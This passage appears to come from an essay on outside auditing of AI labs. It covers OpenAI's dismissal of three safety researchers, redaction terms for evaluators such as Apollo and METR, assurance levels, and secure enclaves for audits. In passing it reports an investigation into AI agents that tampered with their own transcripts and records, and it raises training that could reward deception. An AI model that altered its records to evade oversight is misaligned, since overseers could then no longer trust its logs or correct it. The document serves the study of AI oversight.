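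### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety and alignment, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

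The researchers say that OpenAI used the allegation as a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his denial: "I never shared company IP." According to the letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety bodies, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

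OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. They agreed with the letter that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor its models.

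OpenAI has not published what the three shared or with whom, so outsiders can't tell who is right. If the three passed on unredacted training details without permission, any company would probably have dismissed them. But if they did only what Balesni and Korbak describe, OpenAI punished them for helping an investigation it had invited. Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to drop METR, but the November agreements included METR.

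Whoever is right, the dismissals affect how much evaluators can learn from staff. Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts an evaluator and is not on the approved list. A company can defend this as a way of controlling who discloses what. But an employee who has just watched three colleagues lose their jobs over sensitive information would need considerable courage to approach Apollo with a concern, and such employees may be the ones an auditor most needs to hear from.

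### What companies strike out

A published report reaches every competitor at once, so redaction is the companies' main protection against leaks through findings. The Hugging Face report gives rare examples of what a company considers too valuable to publish. OpenAI removed some figures about the length of the transcripts and had the investigators replace part of one agent's name with "[big]". The private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased the rest.

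These are minor secrets, and the limit on quotations is the hardest restriction to understand. A hundred short passages would be far too few to train a model to imitate the original. They might still show how the original had learned to reason, but 30 passages might show that too.

Redaction did not seem to damage the report much. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Readers can't see these edits, including any softening of the language, the way they can see a gap in the text.

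The terms have become somewhat more open over the year, though not steadily. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's whole post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI could redact the Hugging Face report, but the investigators could state whether anything important was missing. The terms for the monitoring review were stricter. By October, Anthropic had agreed to redact only predefined categories and to let METR criticise its choices.

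Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, as thezvi quotes them, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. So if Apollo found that a training method rewarded deception, it might be able to publish that conclusion but not describe the method. Readers would have to trust Apollo, but they would know that information had been removed.

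Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule prevents an employee's mistaken remark from becoming a published finding, which is fair to the company and probably good for accuracy. But it also gives OpenAI control over claims that only its own staff could support, such as an account of why managers overruled a safety team.

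A company has no good trade-secret reason to hide that it has redacted something. Anthropic's terms go furthest on redactions because they let an evaluator call one unjustified, which puts some pressure on the company to redact sparingly. An independent referee who could read the redacted passage and overrule the company would put more pressure on it, but the published terms do not provide for one.

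### Assurance levels and how much the evaluator takes on trust

AVERI's paper on frontier auditing, by Brundage and colleagues, offers a way of comparing these arrangements. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking, and auditors need to see more at each one:

- At level 1, the auditor can work mostly with the model and the documents the company offers.
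- At level 2, it needs enough internal records and conversations with staff to catch honest mistakes and wishful thinking.
- At level 3, it would need to choose records and interviewees for itself, because a dishonest company would offer a flattering selection.
- At level 4, it would also need to confirm that the records and systems it sees are genuine and that nothing relevant sits elsewhere.

By this reasoning, the Hugging Face inquiry was at about level 2. The investigators cross-checked OpenAI's data and found gaps, but they depended on OpenAI to fill them. Apollo's assessment would have trouble going beyond level 2, however good its researchers are, because OpenAI chooses which staff they talk to and can withhold material. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to level 3, since its team can look around internal systems without requesting each file. But Anthropic invited METR in and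 could presumably ask it to leave.

The confidentiality objection therefore gets stronger as audits become more demanding. A company can satisfy a level 1 auditor without revealing much about its methods. A level 3 auditor needs some freedom to read material the company didn't expect it to request, and the company can't review every secret in advance.

### What secure enclaves could replace

The published terms for these engagements do not rely on secure enclaves. That isn't surprising, since the evaluators worked inside the companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic already controlled the computers that held their secrets.

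The evaluators had more to gain from an enclave. In the Hugging Face inquiry, they sent their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's own service, so a less cooperative company could have seen what they suspected as the inquiry progressed. The evaluators could have chosen an open-weight model and run it on the transcripts inside an enclave, as the auditor-in-a-box prototype does with company records. OpenAI would not have seen the questions, the transcripts would have stayed where they were, and the evaluators would not have needed to trust a model that was itself under investigation.

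The volume of text would have been a problem, however. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, they totaled 6.5 billion. The investigators could have processed them once in about 16 minutes at the limit OpenAI allowed on the third visit. An enclave processing 10,000 tokens a second would have taken seven and a half days, longer than the investigators spent at OpenAI.

An enclave could replace some of the supervision for questions with short answers. An evaluator who wanted to know what share of agents had tried to alter their own records could submit a program and receive a percentage without reading any transcripts. The evaluator would learn few of the company's methods, so the company would have less reason to restrict where the evaluator worked next. But the inquiry also asked how the agents reasoned and how that changed, and the investigators had to read the agents' reasoning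 to answer. They also learned from OpenAI's staff how the company had put the data together, which they could not have learned by running a program on the data.

Enclaves might be more useful for redacted reports. A company could publish a hash of a set of records and let an evaluator's program run on them in an enclave. The signed result would show readers that the program produced the published figure from those records, even if the company had redacted all of them. Apollo's terms would have OpenAI confirm some findings with an "attestation", which is a formal statement by the company under assessment. A hardware signature would be stronger evidence for anything a program can count.

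An enclave would sign a program's count even if the program had missed cases, so readers would still need to know whether it had counted the right things. Wijk and colleagues, for example, searched automatically for agents that had tampered with their transcripts and found 96, but they know of several others that the search missed.
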